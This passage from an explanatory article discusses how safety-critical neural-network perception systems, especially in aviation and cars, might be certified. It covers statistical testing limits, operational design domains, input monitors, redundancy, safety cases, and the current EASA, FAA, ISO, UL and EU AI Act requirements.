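| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 (4 months) |

Testing 1,000 copies of a level A system in parallel would still take 342 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish such low failure rates for any software.

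Regulators nevertheless accept level A software on aircraft because of how it was developed. Engineers trace each requirement to lines of code and check that the tests exercise all of the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at aerospace companies, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this approach does not carry over to neural networks. Nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights, and a single test can exercise the whole network, so full coverage means very little.

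### When the limit does not hold

The 3/N limit holds only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the tests. If some kinds of input are up to ten times as common in use as in the tests, the limit rises to 30/N. If one input in 1,000 comes from conditions that the tests never included, such as snow, the system might fail on all such inputs. The limit then cannot fall below about one in 1,000, however many tests the system passes in other weather.

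The trials must also be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 in an hour, but they may all show the same road in the same light. As evidence about rare conditions, those pictures may count as little more than a single trial.

An attacker can choose inputs deliberately, so even if only one input in a billion causes an error, the system will fail whenever an attacker who has found one presents it. A test that finds no errors also does not show how close the nearest error is. On the spheres, an attack found errors close to typical points even though the 20 million trials had found none.

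Certificates can extend statistical evidence to small deliberate changes in the input. Suppose a verifier proved that a network correctly labels every point in a norm ball around each of 3 million independently drawn images. We could then say with 95% confidence that at most one in a million future images from the same distribution would lack this property. But current methods fail to certify about a quarter of ImageNet images even at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

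### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A high average score can hide failures on inputs very similar to ones that a system handles well. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in 18 large language models that answer questions about text and pictures. They used 544 prompts that are easy for people, grouped into families of four closely related versions. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

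The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% when one success in four was enough to pass a family of related prompt versions. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and versions, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gap between the two family scores was 80.1 percentage points for the weakest of the 18 models.

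Some of this gap is expected, because four independent attempts that each have a 97% chance of success all succeed only 89% of the time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text.

The scores do not estimate how often these models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed on it in four runs. They also tested general-purpose models, and a pedestrian detector may behave differently. Their scoring method would still be useful to an assessor, who could test groups of similar scenes and pass a group only if every answer is correct.

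### Stating where a system may operate

Even without a full specification, engineers can say where and when a car may drive itself. An operational design domain lists the places, weather, light and speeds a system is meant to handle. For example, German regulators first approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in 2021 for dense motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres per hour.

Narrowing the operational design domain removes many difficult situations and makes it easier to collect representative tests. But "light rain in daylight" describes physical conditions rather than pixel values, so a verifier cannot use it to determine which images can occur. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats the operational design domain as central to its guidance on AI. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace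 Center, developers receive no further guidance on how to define one. The paper proposes a framework for doing so.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes another approach, autoSAFE, which derives the operational conditions from recorded data. Engineers can then measure how far these conditions differ from a domain they specified independently. A difference may reveal a condition that one of the two omits, but the comparison will not reveal a condition that both omit. The paper presents this as a possible contribution to an assurance case and does not claim that it satisfies EASA's objectives.

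A data-coverage argument is then meant to show that the training and test data cover the whole domain. If engineers list ten factors, such as rain and the height of the sun, with five settings each, there are nearly 10 million combinations. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 for each combination would take 3,000 failure-free tests per combination, or about 29 billion tests in total.

Engineers can instead check every pair of settings. Each test counts towards 45 pairs, and 75,000 evenly spread tests are enough to establish the same limit for each pair. These tests would reveal a detector that often fails in rain at night. They could miss a failure that occurs only when rain, a low sun and a newly painted road coincide, and they cannot cover a factor missing from the list.

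### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor checks the system's inputs during use and raises an alarm when one looks unlike the training data. The system can then slow down or return control to a person. *CoDANN II*, a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops aircraft vision systems, includes such monitoring in its safety assessment of a camera system for detecting other aircraft.

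If the perception system errs on one input in 10,000 and the monitor misses one in 100 of those errors, one input in a million causes an unnoticed error. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than one error in 100, engineers need about 300 independent errors, and the monitor must catch all of them. Those errors must also resemble the ones that will occur in use, including errors in conditions that nobody anticipated. A sensitive monitor can also raise many false alarms. At one decision per second, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce 36 an hour.

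The monitor has the same difficulty as the system it protects, because it must recognise the edge of a data distribution that nobody can describe. It is in effect another classifier with its own error set. It may also miss adversarial examples that look ordinary, like the errors on the concentric spheres.

Verification can provide a monitor with a precise rule. In guidance published by the University of York, Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe the following steps:

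1. Divide the training data into clusters whose points all have the same label.
2. Use a verifier to find a radius around the centre of each cluster within which the network's label cannot change.
3. In use, trust the network only when the input lies inside one of these verified regions.

Verification guarantees that the label stays the same throughout a region, but the label is correct everywhere only if the region contains no inputs from another class. A rule that accepts only inputs inside verified regions is most practical for networks with a few meaningful inputs. A new photograph usually lies far outside any norm ball that a verifier can handle, so the rule would reject almost every image from the camera.

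### Independent backup channels

A second system can take over when the first fails, or the two can check each other. If one fails once in 10,000 hours and the other once in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in a billion hours. This would meet the limit for level A.

Independence is hard to justify, though. Suppose one in 1,000 of the first system's failures has a cause that also disables the second, such as thick fog. The joint failure rate is then at least one per 10 million hours, 100 times the rate under independence. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, because observing enough joint failures would take as long as testing for the joint rate directly.

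Two camera networks provide poor redundancy because adversarial examples made for one often fool the other. Radar fails for different reasons, so adding a radar channel makes independent failures more plausible. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) recommends a deterministic fallback, a conventional program with predictable behaviour. Engineers can analyse such a program with established methods, but the system still needs a way to decide when to switch to it, and that decision may again depend on a monitor.

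### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. A case for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway might have three premises:

- In the stated conditions, the camera system estimates the aircraft's position to within a metre. Tests support this.
- When conditions are outside those limits, a monitor alerts the pilot in time. Tests and trials with pilots support this.
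- If the position estimates are that accurate, the steering keeps the aircraft on the taxiway. A proof can support this, much like the one for the taxiing aircraft described earlier.

If each premise fails at a known rate, the chance that at least one fails is no greater than the sum of these rates, even if the failures are related. A perfect proof of the third premise therefore cannot make up for weak evidence on the first. If 300,000 independent hours of failure-free tests support the position estimates, the upper limit on the whole argument's failure rate is still no lower than one failure in 100,000 hours.

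In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues build an argument for approving an AI system that lines an aircraft up with a runway. They use a scheme called Overarching Properties, which has three parts. The written requirements must capture what the system is meant to do, the system must meet them in foreseeable conditions, and anything else it does must have no unacceptable effect. For a network that reads camera images, the first part requires a full specification, which nobody can write. The third part requires knowing what the network does on inputs the engineers did not consider.

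A safety case makes such gaps visible because its writers have to state and defend each assumption. But they also decide which assumptions to include, so an independent assessor needs to look for the ones they left out.

### What aviation authorities ask for

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, which it describes as detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The rules cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

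In a conference paper, EASA (2026) calls for evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. The evidence should include robustness testing, data quality controls, performance monitoring and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. The effort should match the risk and how much people rely on the system.

EASA's concept papers give more detail. EASA already applies the first two to individual projects through special conditions. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June and took comments until August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, which may operate without a person present.

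The second issue asks developers for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. One standard bound for a network with N training examples and H possible settings of its weights is

error rate ≤ training error rate + √(ln(20H)/(2N)),

with 95% confidence. A small network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With the 1.3 million training photographs of ImageNet, the last term is about 2.9, or 290 percentage points, which rules out nothing. As *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out, EASA itself acknowledges that bounds from statistical learning theory are usually too loose for large networks. The proposed third issue divides the objective into an a priori part and an a posteriori part.

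Testing on fresh images gives a much tighter limit. With 10,000 images, the last term becomes √(ln(20)/(2N)), or 1.2 percentage points, because the engineers have already fixed the weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the expected evidence as a mixture of extensive testing and theoretical analysis, which may include robustness guarantees. A proof can therefore support an application, but EASA does not require one. EASA (2024) published the results of a research project on representative data, generalisation and robustness, which identified and assessed some practical methods.

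EASA currently accepts learned components only below levels A and B, and only if they were trained offline on labelled data. An international committee is writing a joint standard (ED-324 in Europe, ARP6983 in the United States), whose first version covers only levels C and D. In August 2025, the two bodies responsible, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

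The FAA decides case by case. It has told industry that it expects requirements and evidence for six characteristics of a trained model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues report the agency's concern that ED-324 emphasises the development process over the finished system.

The FAA and Collins Aerospace have agreed on a method for showing that one neural network complies with existing rules. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who makes the decision, and the function is at level D. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation, so engineers can check its answers against the algorithm's, as they could for ACAS Xu. The agreement therefore does not show how to approve a system when no formula gives the correct answers.

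Perception systems have taken longer to approve. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean expected approval by early 2025 for a camera system that helps pilots of small aircraft notice other traffic. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to grant its first formal AI approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 paper still describes AI assistance for aircrew as under exploration. It names no approved perception system, although one could have gained approval under a special condition.

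### Road vehicles and the EU AI Act

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, choose and check data against them, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for a self-driving vehicle and lists the topics the case must address. It also requires independent assessment. Both standards rely on measurements as evidence, but neither sets a minimum robust accuracy or requires a mathematical proof.

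Following these documents does not by itself permit a manufacturer to sell a car. In the United States, manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, while European authorities approve a type of vehicle before sale. Drive Pilot gained its approval under UN Regulation 157 three years before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. That regulation combines driving tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents.

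Cameras for driver assistance now usually rely on neural networks, so European authorities have in effect approved learned perception as part of larger systems. Those systems have other safeguards. Drive Pilot, for example, also uses radar and lidar, and it alerts the driver to take over when it reaches the limits of its domain. Its approval is therefore weak evidence of how safe the camera network would be alone.

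Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider's instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. Providers must also address attacks, including adversarial examples, where appropriate, but the article sets no perturbation radius, norm or minimum score. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

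An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. For aircraft and cars, the requirements take effect through their own sector laws, so EASA is writing its own specifications.

| Framework | Main evidence | Learned perception approved on this basis |
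|---|---|---|
| EASA's guidance and proposed rules | Documented argument with measured performance and robustness | None named in EASA's September 2026 paper |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Documented development process with tests | None, because it is still a draft |
| FAA case-by-case agreements | Measured characteristics of the trained model | The agreed method is for an altitude adviser |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Documented argument | Does not itself grant approval |
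| UL 4600 | Safety case with independent assessment | Does not itself grant approval |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Declared accuracy and documented protective measures | None, because the duties do not yet apply |

### Bounded uses and very low failure rates

Many engineers think this kind of evidence is enough for modest functions. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford, a Collins Aerospace representative, argues that engineers don't need to "reinvent assurance". Ford thinks they should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network.

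Testing before deployment is feasible for level D, where 3,000 representative hours without a failure are enough. For level C, 100 test units running in parallel could accumulate the necessary 300,000 hours in about four months. The tests would have to cover varied conditions, and the result would not apply to deliberate attacks.

The argument depends on the function remaining a minor aid in practice. A traffic detector may count as minor because the pilot is still expected to look out of the window. If it works well for a year, the pilot may look less often, and an aircraft that the detector misses becomes much more dangerous. EASA warns that people may trust AI systems too much and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. An assessor would therefore need evidence about both the network and how pilots behave when using the system.

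In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) consider provable guarantees essential for decisions that could cause serious harm. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report from US transport authorities, describes continuing uncertainty about how to approve machine learning with confidence. EASA's exclusion of levels A and B is consistent with both.

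Conventional software has written requirements that engineers can trace to the code, and decades of use have shown how well this works. Learned perception has neither a complete specification nor a comparable record at levels A and B. These differences are a reason to hold networks to a higher standard, even though nobody has demonstrated a rate of 10⁻⁹ for conventional software by testing either.

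Gradual deployment can build an operating record, and the FAA plans to begin with less critical uses and expand from there. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year without a failure, the first year would support a claim of at most one failure per million hours. Reaching one per billion would take 1,000 years at that rate, and strictly speaking, the count would have to restart after every retraining.
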